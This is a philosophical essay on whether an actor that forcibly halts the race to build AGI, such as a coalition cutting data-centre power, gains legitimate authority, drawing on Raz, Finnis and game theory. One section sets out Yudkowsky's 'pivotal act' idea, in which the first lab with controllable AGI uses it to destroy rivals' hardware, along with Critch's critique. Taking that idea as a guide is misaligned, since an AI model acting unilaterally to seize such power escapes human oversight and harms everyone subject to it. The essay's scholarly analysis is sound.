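# Ending the AGI race as a coordination problem: does it give the actor who ends it legitimate authority?

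## The race, the actor who ends it, and what authority means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, backed by governments, are trying to build it. Some of the people involved think it could end in catastrophe, but they carry on partly because they expect someone else to build it if they do not. Political philosophers have an argument about somewhat similar situations. When people need to act together and cannot manage it unaided, an actor who gets them to do so may gain the standing to tell them what to do. Applied to AI, this argument would give authority to whoever ended the race to build AGI.

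Suppose two companies in rival countries are each perhaps a year from AGI. Each employs safety researchers who want more time and managers who reply that the other company will not wait. The two governments reason similarly, since neither wants to learn what the other would do with a decisive lead. Then a third actor, a coalition of states, finds a way to shut down large data centres remotely. It orders both companies to stop every training run above a certain size by Friday and to admit inspectors on Monday. It cuts the power to one site for an hour to show that it can enforce the order, and both companies stop the runs.

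In one sense the companies had to stop. But suppose one of them owns a site that the coalition does not know about, big enough to continue the work in secret. If the company stopped only because of the threat, it has no reason to stop work at the secret site. If building dangerous AGI is wrong regardless of the order, the company ought to stop there too, but the order did not create that duty. Saying that the coalition has authority means that its order did create a duty, which the company did not have on Thursday, to stop on Friday at that size of training run.

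### Pivotal acts

On the usual account, each developer in the race hopes to gain by being first or fears what will happen if another is, so each moves faster and takes less care than it would alone. The idea that one actor might end the race with a single act comes mostly from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that restraint among the leading developers would only delay the danger, because the chips used for training (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He gave no derivation of those figures, but the argument depends only on weaker and weaker actors becoming able to build a dangerous system. Building a weak and safe system does not help either, because it does not stop anyone else from building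 a strong one.

So he thinks the first group with an AGI it can control must use it for a "pivotal act", one large deed that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, which he says he does not advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also denies that anyone will find a gentler substitute, since nothing whose weakness alone makes it safe could hold back every other project on Earth.

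In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first laboratory to succeed should wreck the others' hardware. He argues that if a laboratory is known to plan this, its rivals have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and this fear makes them race harder. The laboratory also has other options, such as showing alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AGI developers to plan the shutdown. He proposes replacing the pivotal act with a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change.

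One reader of Critch's essay objected that frightening demonstrations had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, virology that makes pathogens more dangerous. Another doubted the pivotal act itself, arguing that governments would treat the team that melted the GPUs as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, so the team would have to defeat their armies and then become, more or less, a world government.

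The second complaint raises the question of authority. A single act of sabotage creates no rules for anyone to obey, but a lasting halt has to be administered. Somebody has to set the size limit, send inspectors, grant exceptions for medical research and settle the resulting disputes. A race-ending actor is a state, company, coalition or AI system that can stop all others from building dangerous AGI and does so. The halt is the outcome in which all parties stop the dangerous work or sharply slow it.

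### Power, obedience and the right to command

The coalition plainly has power over the two companies, but a bank robber has power too. As Owens observes in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, robbers use the imperative but feel no need to present themselves as entitled to the money or as placing anyone under an obligation.

An actor has de facto authority when people generally obey it, largely because many of them believe that it has the right to command. The entry on authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Authority*, 2004, revised in October 2025) adds that the believers may be only some important group, such as officials. If regulators in both countries came to regard the coalition's orders as binding, and most developers fell into line, the coalition would have de facto authority whether or not the regulators were right. Legitimate authority is the thing that they would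 believe it to have. (Writers outside political philosophy, following Max Weber, often say "legitimate authority" when they mean that people accept an authority as legitimate. A poll could establish that much. It could not establish that anyone has a duty to obey.)

Threats complicate this because they can create moral reasons to comply as well as prudential ones. The encyclopedia describes an example that David Enoch borrows from David Estlund. A dictator's child gives an order, and if people ignore it, the father's government will respond with violence. Anyone who cares about the likely victims has good reason to obey, but it would be odd to conclude that the child has authority. Similarly, if the coalition would respond to secret AI work by blacking out a city, the company has a strong moral reason to close its hidden site, but that reason is no evidence that the coalition has any standing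 to give orders.

Even among philosophers the word "authority" covers more than one status, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three:

- A liberty to rule. The actor does no wrong in issuing directives and enforcing them. Nothing follows about whether anyone must obey.
- A power to impose duties. By issuing a directive the actor changes what others are morally bound to do, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Drivers then have a duty to keep to 55, and a further duty not to obstruct the police.
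- A right to rule. The actor has the liberty and the power, and also a claim on its subjects' obedience.

A coalition with only the liberty to rule is permitted to close the hidden site if it finds it, but the company may have no duty to close the site first. If the coalition has the power to impose duties, its order binds the company even while the site remains undiscovered. A right to rule would add that the company wrongs the coalition if it disobeys. Some philosophers also defend a weaker duty, which would forbid the company to hamper the inspectors without requiring it to obey.

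The argument about the race concerns legitimate authority in the sense of the moral power to impose duties on others by issuing directives. A directive is an instruction that its author means others to follow because the author issued it, not because of the merits of the action. A speed limit is a directive, but it plays no part in the reasoning of a driver who keeps to 55 only because the road is icy.

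### Raz's three theses and a further condition

Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, thought an instruction could never bind anyone in this way. In his view, each person has a duty always to act on her own moral assessment, and someone who does a thing because she was told to has neglected that duty. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz takes this worry seriously and asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority can justify this by helping people act on reasons they already have. He builds it from three theses.

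According to the dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the subjects and bear on what they should do in the circumstances. For instance, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, and a tax law sets that share. Kirby, in *The Service Conception* (2017), reads the thesis as requiring an authority's commands to come from its own attempt to weigh the subjects' reasons. A coalition that ordered a halt so it could finish its own AGI undisturbed would seem to fail this test, even if the halt happened to suit everybody.

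According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the subject's other reasons instead of being added to them. Suppose the company's scientists have concluded that the coalition set its limit on training runs at half what it should be. If the directive binds, the company sets that conclusion aside instead of weighing it against the directive. The replacement can have limits. A manager's instruction may displace an employee's view that another method would be quicker, but not the objection that the job is dangerous or immoral. Critics find this irrational, since a rule sometimes gives the wrong result and people can discover this only by looking at the particular case. Raz replies that people do better if they depart from a rule only where it has clearly gone wrong than if they reopen the question every time.

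Under the normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B is likely to conform better to the reasons that apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by acting on those reasons directly. The coalition could therefore have authority over one company but not the other, or over training runs but not chip exports.

Raz adds the condition that, on the matter in question, it must be more important to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. A panel of government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose his own. States will no doubt say that their technology policy is likewise theirs to decide. The comparison with friendship looks weak to the extent that one state's mistake could kill everyone else, but it is stronger for the details of a halt, such as which industries bear the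 cost.

Raz treats reasons as facts, so, as Kirby explains, a person can have a reason without believing that she has it. An actor who ends the race can therefore serve a party's reasons while frustrating what that party wants. But Raz also wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because people cannot reliably follow an authority that they have no reliable way of recognising. Kirby thinks that these two strands of Raz's work conflict. If subjects must hold a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate, they still rely on their own judgement when they obey, but a government cannot claim authority over citizens whose mistaken values lead them to deny that it has any. Without the requirement, the government keeps its authority but its subjects lose their self-reliance. Placani (2021) doubts that authorities can feasibly meet the knowability condition.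 It looks hard to meet when two governments that distrust each other face a third party's ultimatum with a short deadline.

### Four games and the idea of salience

Whether following a directive helps someone act on their reasons depends on how their best choice varies with what others do. Game theorists have names for the common patterns, and four of them matter here.

Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road face a pure coordination problem, because neither minds which side they use as long as both keep left or both keep right. Two friends who want to meet for coffee have a slightly harder problem if each prefers the café nearer their own home, though each would rather cross town than drink alone.

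In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a fallen tree blocks the lane between two neighbours, and moving it takes both of them. Each would rather clear the lane together than stay in bed, but would rather stay in bed than turn up alone. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve. Two fishermen share a lake, and each earns more by fishing at full rate, whatever the other does. But if both do so, the stock falls and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

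The table lists illustrative payoffs for the four cases, with the first person's before the second's. An outcome is stable if neither person could do better by changing only their own choice.

| Game | Both choose the first option | Only the first person does | Only the second person does | Neither does | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road (left or right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both left; both right |
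| Cafés (north or south) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | Both north; both south |
| Tree (turn up or stay in bed) | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | Both turn up; both stay in bed |
| Lake (hold back or fish fully) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both fish fully |

The tree and the lake are easy to confuse, because in both, two people can end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. They differ in how trust affects each person's best choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other person cooperates. A neighbour who turns up at the tree can expect 3*p*, and one who stays in bed gets 2 for certain, so turning up is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. If something raises each neighbour's confidence from a half to three quarters, such as a message that both know the other has read, the better choice changes from staying in bed to turning up.

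At the lake, holding back yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and fishing fully yields 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Fishing fully therefore yields 1 more, however much the fishermen trust each other. A fine of more than 1 for fishing fully would make holding back the better choice, but the fishermen would then be holding back because of the fine, and a robber could impose one without any legitimate authority.

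In the narrow, game-theoretic sense, a coordination problem is a situation with several possible joint solutions, where every player prefers any of them to having no solution. The road and café examples fit this definition, but the lake example does not. The tree example is a borderline case because one of its two stable outcomes is the failure to cooperate. John Finnis, who with Raz is the main source of the argument about authority, uses the term more broadly. He applies it to cases where people can gain large benefits only by acting together, and must settle on some pattern and keep to it even if some of them dislike it.

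When a coordination problem has several solutions, people need a way to settle on the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not confer. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices were no better in themselves than many others, but they stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called this property salience and listed it with agreement and precedent as ways for people to coordinate. A salient solution doesn't have to be a good one, only conspicuous enough that people expect one another to choose it.

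### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for the race-ending actor's authority runs as follows:

1. The developers and their governments each have reason to want a halt rather than a race.
2. They cannot reach a halt by themselves.
3. The actor's directive makes one particular halt salient, with a date, a limit and a means of checking, so that each party can expect the others to keep to it.
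4. So each party conforms better to its own reasons by following the directive than by acting on its own judgement.
5. So the actor has legitimate authority over the parties, as far as the halt is concerned.

This argument is a reconstruction. Raz and Finnis developed their theories for states and legal systems, and Yudkowsky and Critch disagree about whether anyone could safely carry out a pivotal act and how planning one affects everyone else. Steps 1 to 4 apply the theory of coordination to the race, and step 5 applies the normal justification thesis.

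Step 4 follows easily if the parties are in the neighbours' position. A public order lets each of them know what the other will probably do, which is all they lacked. If they are in the fishermen's position, a salient halt makes it easier for each of them to cheat, and premise 3 gives a party no reason to stop that it did not already have. The actor can make cheating impossible, but the more completely it does so, the less its directive adds, since nobody needs a duty not to do what he cannot do. Authority can add something mainly where the actor cannot prevent cheating, as at the company's hidden site.

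The last step is open to doubt even if the rest holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their orders is therefore the best way for him to act on his own reason to slow weapons production. The normal justification thesis then seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which is hard to believe. One response is that authority exists only within a minimally just scheme of cooperation. Another, from Nathan Adams, is that an actor needs standing to issue commands, and gets it only if it is sufficiently trustworthy and recognises the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. On his view, a coalition whose first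 act was to cut the power to somebody's data centre would not yet have that standing.

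## Raz: authority as help in doing what one already has reason to do

Christiano's case and Adams's reply concern who can hold authority. A prior question is how an order could give a company a new duty. Raz answers it most clearly with an example about barbecues.

### The barbecue ban

Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, assumes that everyone has reason to preserve the countryside. Popular spots would do better if nobody lit barbecues there, but everybody does. The damage is already so bad that a visitor who goes without one makes no difference. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few designated places. Raz concludes that the visitor now has an obligation to obey the ban, because it might reverse the trend.

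The visitor always had reason to care about the countryside, but she had no reason to give up her own barbecue, since doing so would not have helped. The ban gives her a reason because she can now expect other people to stop, or at least enough of them for her own restraint to do a little good.

This can be put in symbols, although Raz does not do so. Let *q* be the share of visitors she expects to refrain, *B*(*q*) the good that her own restraint would then do, and *c* the value of the barbecue she gives up. She ought to refrain when *B*(*q*) is greater than *c*. When *q* is close to zero, so is *B*(*q*). Suppose *B*(*q*) exceeds *c* once *q* passes 0.6. If the ban raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.8, she now ought to refrain, although she has learned nothing new about barbecues or grass.

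Raz requires only that the ban have some chance of working. That seems right for a visitor who would lose only a sausage. But a company that could lose its lead in AGI has a much larger *c*, so it would need much better evidence that others will comply.

Many duties do not depend on what other people do. Murder is wrong no matter how many others commit it, and Raz thinks the same is true of recklessly putting others at risk. A law against such acts can deter people who would otherwise commit them, but it gives conscientious people no new reason to refrain. So if a training run is reckless, the company ought to stop it whatever its rivals do, and the coalition's order gives it no new reason to stop. The coordination argument applies only to a developer whose reason to stop depends heavily on whether others stop.

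Real developers may not be like that. Suppose five of them each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 41%. If one developer stops alone, it falls to about 34%, so stopping alone does far more good than it did at the beauty spot. The developer might reply that without a careful competitor the other four would take more risks. If each of their chances rose to 13%, the total would be about 43%, slightly worse than if the developer had carried on. These figures are invented, but the barbecue case fits a developer only to the extent that the others' added risk would cancel the benefit of stopping alone.

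### Knowing best and arranging matters

Raz contrasts the barbecue ban with an example in which he works with tools that could injure passers-by, and the government issues rules about equipment and precautions. He ought to follow the rules because the experts who wrote them are much more reliable on the subject than he is. He would have the same duty even if nobody else in the country used such tools. Raz says the law "knows best" in this case, whereas with barbecues it "can best arrange matters".

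Expertise can give an authority legitimacy over some people but not others. Raz says that if he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him about their safety. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of a doctor called Eboo. Eboo has authority over Andy, who knows nothing about medicine, on which drug Andy should take. His authority over Dave, another doctor, is less certain. But if worry about his own illness distorts Dave's judgement, Eboo may have authority over him even if Dave knows slightly more than Eboo does.

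The leading AI developers are in Dave's position. They probably understand their systems better than a coalition of states would, and can fairly doubt that the coalition knows best. The coalition could answer that money and rivalry distort the developers' judgement. Neither point affects the argument from coordination. Even a perfectly informed and impartial ecologist would have no more reason than anyone else to give up her barbecue before the ban, and just as much reason after it.

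In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz lists five considerations that can satisfy the normal justification thesis:

- The authority is wiser than its subjects about what they should do.
- It has a steadier will, less open to bias, weakness or temptation.
- People who aim directly at what they have reason to do are likely to defeat their own purpose, and do better to follow an authority instead.
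- Deciding for oneself costs more in time, resources or anxiety than it is worth.
- The authority is better placed to achieve something that individuals have reason to achieve but cannot, provided that people acknowledge its legitimacy.

Coordination belongs under the last of these. The proviso matters for a race-ending actor because a coalition that everyone regards as saboteurs may be able to arrange very little except by force.

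In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 2006 article, Raz says that expertise and coordination, as grounds for authority, are inseparable in the ordinary work of governments. Choosing a sensible limit for training runs takes technical knowledge, and getting everyone to keep to it takes coordination. But a company that could choose a better limit than the coalition may be unable to get its rivals to respect it.

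### What Raz means by coordination

In a footnote to the 1985 article, Raz says he uses "coordination" in its ordinary sense, and calls the game theorists' sense "narrow and artificial". His 1986 definition, which Hershovitz quotes, is closer to theirs. A coordination problem exists where the vast majority have sufficient reason to prefer whatever action the vast majority is likely to take. This still differs from the game theorists' definition because it refers to what people have reason to prefer, which may not be what they do prefer, and because it allows a few exceptions.

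By 2006 Raz had broadened his idea of coordination. To coordinate many agents, he says, is just to get or enable them to play their various parts in a plan likely to produce some intended result. In one of his examples, somebody has to take charge of the rescue at the scene of an accident, and if a person who can do it is there, the others have a moral duty to defer to her. Unlike drivers on a road, they need not all do the same thing. One may have to hold back the traffic while another looks for blankets.

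Raz broadened the idea partly in answer to writers who thought that governments need no right to rule in order to coordinate people. On their view, a government need only make one outcome conspicuous, and a convention of the kind Lewis described will do the rest. Raz replies that political problems seldom have this form. People often don't know that they need to coordinate, or they disagree about how to do it. A reasonably successful government that is legitimate on other grounds may therefore also be an authority, at least in some areas, on when coordination is called for. (*Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) contends that even coordination problems in the wide sense do not require an authority of Raz's kind.)

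He also points out that people can have goals that are not worth achieving. A government should pursue only schemes to which people ought to be committed, or which serve goals they ought to have. This affects how we classify the barbecue case. If a visitor would most like to have the only barbecue in a valley that everyone else keeps clean, her wants put her in the same position as the fishermen at the lake. But if a clean valley matters more than her lunch, she has better reason to refrain once others do, and her reasons are like those of the neighbours with the fallen tree. Similarly, a company may want above all to win the race and still have better reason to stop. A committed racer would rather have everyone race than everyone halt. Whether it also has better reason to stop depends on what reasons it has apart from its preferences.

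In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz also holds that an authority can help in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. The fishermen have reason to want their situation changed, and neither can change it alone. But the barbecue argument has to be altered before it applies to them, because greater trust does not make holding back the better choice at the lake. If the payoffs measure the strength of the fishermen's reasons rather than their income, either the authority has to change the payoffs or the fishermen need a further reason to hold back, such as fairness, that the payoffs omit.

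### A developer that would stop if others did

Suppose the first of the two companies is a conditional racer, meaning that it races only because it expects others to and would stop if they stopped. The numbers below stand for the strength of its reasons, including its reasons to care about other people, and not for its profits.

| | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company halts | 10 | 0 |
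| The company races | 6 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival halts. Halting is worth 10*p* to the company, and racing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Halting is better when *p* is above one half. Before the coalition's order, the company puts *p* at 0.3, so halting is worth 3 and racing is worth 4.6. On these figures it ought to race, although it has most reason to want both companies to halt.

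The coalition then issues its order publicly, with a date, a size limit and a promise of inspectors. If this raises *p* to 0.7, halting is worth 7 and racing 5.4, so the company ought to stop. The order makes stopping worthwhile by making it likely that the rival will stop too, although AGI is as dangerous as before and the company is no more public-spirited. If the rival's government had publicly told the rival to ignore the order, *p* would stay near 0.3 and the company would still have better reason to race.

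The inspectors need a separate justification, since the company never had any reason, or any means, to inspect its rival's data centres. Raz answers that reasons are nested. No resident has a reason to levy taxes and spend the money on job training. But if residents have reason to improve their economic position, a common authority that can do this by taxing and training can act on that reason in a way that they could not. Its actions then give them new reasons, such as a reason to pay the tax. Likewise, the company's general reason to avoid a catastrophe can support an inspection regime that only the coalition can run, and once the regime exists the company has reason to let the inspectors in.

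So far the company could do without authority. It could treat the order as news about its rival, recalculate, and stop because stopping is now worth more than racing. Raz needs to show that the company does better by treating the order as binding, and the strongest case for this comes from what happens after the halt begins. Suppose that in March a rumour spreads that the rival has resumed work, and *p* falls to 0.45. Halting is now worth 4.5 and racing 4.9, so a company that recalculates every week will restart its training runs. Its rival knows this, and may restart first. If each company takes the order to have settled the matter, and knows that the other does too, a rumour is less likely to undo the halt. This fits the pre-emption thesis, but it does not settle whether the companies need to be bound by the order or only to expect each other to act as if they were.

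The order displaces any ordinary reason against stopping, such as the revenue the company will lose. It also displaces any reason why the coalition should not have issued the order, for example that developers should have set their own limits or that the order will have bad side effects. Raz assumes that the coalition's job was to weigh these reasons in advance. The order does not displace reasons in favour of stopping, so the company may stop because the work is dangerous, because of the order, or for both reasons.

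The company may also keep thinking about the displaced reasons and arguing in public for a higher limit. Hershovitz gives the example of a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers. He can remain a fan, but he must not let that influence his official decisions. Hershovitz adds that a clearly mistaken order may not displace any reasons. If a misprint set the limit at a thousandth of the intended figure and so closed every university laboratory, the company would not have to treat the figure as settled.

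The case is harder if the company's own government orders it to carry on. Raz thinks that people can be subject to several authorities on one matter, as children are to parents and schools. If the authorities' directives clash, their subjects have to judge as best they can which is the more reliable guide. Whether the coalition may override the government therefore depends on whether the company would conform better to its reasons by following the coalition on this point, not on whether the coalition can cut off the company's electricity.

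The company also cannot assume that the coalition passes the test. According to Raz, more important matters deserve more inquiry, and a body has no authority on a matter if a reasonable inquiry would not reveal that its authority is justified. When human extinction is a possible outcome, a reasonable inquiry would be long.

If the company does satisfy itself that its rival has stopped, the order binds it even at the secret site. The company would then get 6 by racing in secret and 10 by keeping to the halt, so it has reason to close the site whether or not anyone ever finds it. A free rider most prefers to race while others halt, so its preferences would give it no such reason. The order would bind it only if it had reasons to halt that its preferences do not reflect.

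### How far the authority reaches

On this argument the coalition has authority over the halt and its upkeep, including the limit, the starting date, the inspections and any changes that new hardware makes necessary, but not over AI policy in general. Raz considers an authority that makes good rules about safety at work and then extends its remit to safety at home. The benefits at work might be large enough for the combined remit to satisfy the normal justification thesis, even if people judge safety in their own homes better than the authority does. To rule this out, he requires an authority to meet his conditions across its whole area, with no distinguishable part in which people can know that it fails to meet them.

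Without that rule, a coalition that saved the world from one training run could cite that success to claim authority over chatbots' political opinions. The rule leaves hard cases because many measures might count as upkeep. Inspectors might want to monitor chip factories, then published research, then researchers' private messages. The coalition would have to show that developers do better by deferring to it on each of these. For private messages, it would also have to show that conforming to reason matters more than deciding for oneself.

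A coordinating rule can be a poor guide even within its area. Raz observes that legislators write such rules so that people can understand them and officials can enforce them without corruption or harassment. A person who understands a rule's purpose may therefore have reason to do more than it requires, and may sometimes have no reason to follow one of its simplifications. A limit on the size of training runs is such a simplification. If the company learns how to build something dangerous below the limit, it should not build it, even though the order permits it.

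A harmless run above the limit, perhaps for a weather model, is a less clear case. The rival cannot tell from outside that the run is harmless, so it will be less confident if the company makes an exception for itself. This gives the company a reason to apply for an exemption first. But that reason disappears if nobody could detect the run, and Raz accepts that undiscovered offences generally do not make a government less effective. The coordination argument therefore gives the company a much weaker reason, if any, to avoid modelling the weather in secret than its strong reason to avoid doing dangerous work in secret.

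Some reasons to comply have nothing to do with authority. Raz imagines that he opposes his government's approval of nuclear power stations and could block the roads to the building sites. He thinks he ought not to, because success would encourage others to coerce the government and would weaken a government that is on the whole just. This reason does not give the government authority over him on nuclear power. A foreign state could have the same reason not to interfere, and no one would say it was under the government's authority. Likewise, a neutral state that rejected the coalition's claim to rule might still have good reason not to smuggle chips to one of the companies.

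Authority based on coordination also depends on whether people are likely to follow the directive. Raz does not think every legitimate authority needs power. He says the Polish government in exile in London was arguably legitimate in 1940, though it had no power over the population of Poland. But he adds that in other circumstances legitimacy may depend on a government's prospects of gaining effective control. A coordinating authority seems to need such prospects, because if most visitors ignore the barbecue ban, each visitor's restraint is useless again. Likewise, if the rival company defied the coalition and kept its data centres running, the conditional racer would lose its reason to halt.

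Meeting Raz's conditions may not make an authority legitimate, even where people comply. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that by 2010 Raz held that his conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may also count. One could therefore still object to how the coalition gained its power, or to what it did to the first data centre.

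For Raz, coordination explains why some laws bind some people. He never meant cases like the barbecue ban to establish a general duty of obedience, and he denies that even a just state's laws bind everyone on every matter, though Finnis disputes this. The coalition's authority is limited in the same way. If it ordered the company the following week to hand over its unreleased models, Friday's duty to stop would not support the new order. The coalition would have to show that developers have reason to surrender their models together and cannot arrange to do so without an order.

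## Finnis: without unanimity, only authority can coordinate

Raz judges an authority's legitimacy separately for each person and each matter. The legal philosopher John Finnis starts from the group. People who need to act together have to settle on a plan, and he thinks someone who dislikes the plan can still have a duty to follow it. This view makes it easier for a race-ending actor to claim legitimate authority than Raz's does, since the coalition would not have to show each company that obeying serves that company's own reasons.

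### Unanimity or authority

In a 1980 book, Finnis accepts that foolishness and selfishness are good reasons for a group to have authority, but he argues that intelligent and dedicated people may need it even more. Such people think of more ways to do things and keep looking for better ones. Six architects who all care about a new hospital may draw up six good plans, but nobody can pour the foundations until somebody chooses one.

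Finnis says that a group can make such a choice in only two ways, by unanimity or by authority. He counts an exchange of promises as unanimity because the parties must agree on the same terms. The agreement also has to last. Two companies that promise each other in January to limit their training runs may no longer agree in June, when one has bought faster chips. If they still keep to the limit, either they accept the authority of a rule that people must keep their promises, or some person or body is holding them to the limit.

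Authority in this sense does not require a ruler. Finnis's example is the customary international law on warships passing through another state's coastal waters. States come to think that there should be a common rule, and that letting ships pass on the surface under their own flag would be a suitable one. Once enough states think and act this way, the rule can bind even those that took no part in making it. Custom can work because states find it easier to agree that there should be a rule than to agree on its content, and easier still to agree that custom is an acceptable way of making rules.

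But custom is clumsy, because it can leave people unsure whether a rule exists yet and whom it binds. Finnis thinks any energetic community needs somebody who can settle matters faster, especially a community facing military, economic or ecological disaster. Two companies a year away from AGI would hardly have time to develop a custom.

### Four plans for one river

In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis (1985) develops the argument with Raz's example of a polluted river and describes four ways of managing the river.

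| Scheme | What people do | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean river | Nobody pollutes it | Drinkable water, fish, swimming, a pleasant view |
| Free sewer | Anyone may dump waste | Cheap disposal, no cost of policing |
| Paid sewer | Anyone who pays a fee may dump without limit | Fairly cheap disposal, and money for other water supplies and health services |
| Limited dumping | Inspectors control the amount and kind of waste | Some fish, some enjoyment of the river, a low rate of infection |

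He then supposes that a quarter of the population favours each scheme. If everyone follows the scheme they think best, each scheme gets about 25% compliance, and he says none will bring significant benefits. People have to act almost unanimously even though they disagree widely about what is best. In his view, they can do so only if nearly all of them accept that some procedure has settled the question. If the procedure selected limited dumping, those who wanted a clean river must treat that as the plan, and must still do so next year.

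The free sewer doesn't quite fit this reasoning. If a quarter of the population dumps whatever it likes, the river is already close to being a sewer, and the dumpers get cheap disposal without anyone's cooperation. Only the other three schemes need broad compliance. This makes the example closer to the AGI race. Some people may want a complete stop, others a licence for each large training run, and others a tax on computing to pay for defences. If each group follows its own plan, the race continues, since it doesn't require anyone's agreement.

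One might hope to find the right scheme by adding up what people want. Finnis replies with a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which says that every fair method of combining individual preferences can produce a circle. Suppose, to leave out the paid sewer, that three equal groups rank the other schemes like this:

- Anglers prefer the clean river to limited dumping, and limited dumping to the sewer.
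- Manufacturers prefer limited dumping to the sewer, and the sewer to the clean river.
- Taxpayers prefer the sewer to the clean river, and the clean river to limited dumping, because they think a ban costs less to police than a quota.

Of the three groups, two prefer the clean river to limited dumping, two prefer limited dumping to the sewer, and two prefer the sewer to the clean river. If the first vote is between the clean river and limited dumping, and the winner then faces the sewer, the sewer wins. If the first vote is between limited dumping and the sewer, the clean river wins. The chairman therefore chooses the result by setting the order of voting. The losers can be told to comply because the procedure produced a decision, but not because the public really wanted this scheme.

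### What Finnis means by coordination

Finnis thinks the game theorists' coordination problem is too easy to explain why we need law. Once two friends know which café they are meeting at, neither has any reason to go to the other one, so they don't need a duty to keep to the plan. But a factory owner who knows that the river scheme allows only limited dumping may still have a strong reason to dump more. Many people may also prefer no scheme to any of the schemes on offer, which the game theorists' definition rules out.

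The prisoner's dilemma includes the temptation to cheat but gives people no motive to resist it. Players who care only about their own payoffs would support an enforceable rule and then break it whenever they could do so secretly. Finnis thinks real people can escape the dilemma because they may also want a fair outcome, and may want it more than a further gain for themselves. Wanting a fair outcome is different from altruism. Two people who each try only to benefit the other can end up worse off than two selfish people would.

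His own, broader sense of a coordination problem therefore has three conditions:

- Acting together would bring significant benefits to significant numbers of people, who could not in practice get them otherwise.
- People share enough of an interest to make some form of joint action attractive.
- The difficulty is to select a pattern of action in such a way that people will actually follow it.

The fishermen's lake meets these conditions, and so, on most accounts, does the race. But the broader definition has a price. In the café case, each friend's reason to go along with the solution is part of the definition. Finnis's definition allows for people who would rather not go along, so he has to find them a reason from somewhere else. (Leslie Green's criticism of coordination theories, which belongs with the case against them, came before Finnis had drawn the distinction clearly, as he admits.)

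### Why the farmer complies

Finnis looks for that reason by considering a farmer whose land drains into the river. The farmer thinks the anti-pollution policy is a mistake. It will cost him money and, he believes, bring him no benefit. It may also hurt the national economy, because exporters will have to compete with foreign firms that don't have to follow such a law.

Campaigners first try to persuade the farmer with leaflets and appeals to community spirit. Finnis thinks these give him no sufficient reason to change his methods, since he has considered the policy and rejected it. If some of his neighbours voluntarily stop polluting, that does not give him sufficient reason either, because he may think they are mistaken too.

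Then the legislature passes a law. The farmer still thinks the policy is wrong, but he now also considers what other laws do for him. They stop his neighbours from burning down his barns, make his customers pay for what they buy, and make strangers pay the taxes that keep up the price of his crops. Many of these people would sometimes prefer not to comply. He expects them to obey even laws they voted against, so he concludes that he should obey this one, even where he could pollute without being caught.

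Finnis calls this a "seamless web". Because courts do not let people choose which laws to follow, the law connects the farmer with people he will never meet, and connects his burdens this year with benefits he received long ago or will need when he is old. Finnis says that without the law the farmer could reasonably be fairly indifferent to the campaigners' concerns, but once it exists he has to recognise that they carry burdens of their own for the good of the same community.

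This still does not explain why the farmer should accept the legislature's decision rather than, for example, the bishop's. Finnis answers that the legal system has general salience. Schelling's information booth solved one problem, but a legal system offers a recognised way of finding the solution to every such problem. People have good reason to give it that status if it is not only conspicuous but also produces clear decisions quickly, keeps them stable, applies them to everyone, and restrains cheats through procedures that leave little room for officials' whims or interests. Lawyers call these qualities of a legal system the rule of law.

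Finnis (2011), in *Philosophy of Law*, calls the farmer's duty presumptive, meaning that other moral considerations can defeat it. Its strength depends on how just the law is and on what other duties the person has. If the law required the farmer to flood a neighbouring village to dilute the waste, the web of benefits would not oblige him to do it.

### Authority goes to those who can settle the question

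The farmer's legislature was already in place when it passed the law. But some authority has to come first, and Finnis's account of how that happens is the part of his theory that most favours an actor who ends the race. He thinks authority in a community belongs to those who can in fact settle its coordination problems effectively. He calls this the first and most fundamental principle about who should have authority, though not the last word.

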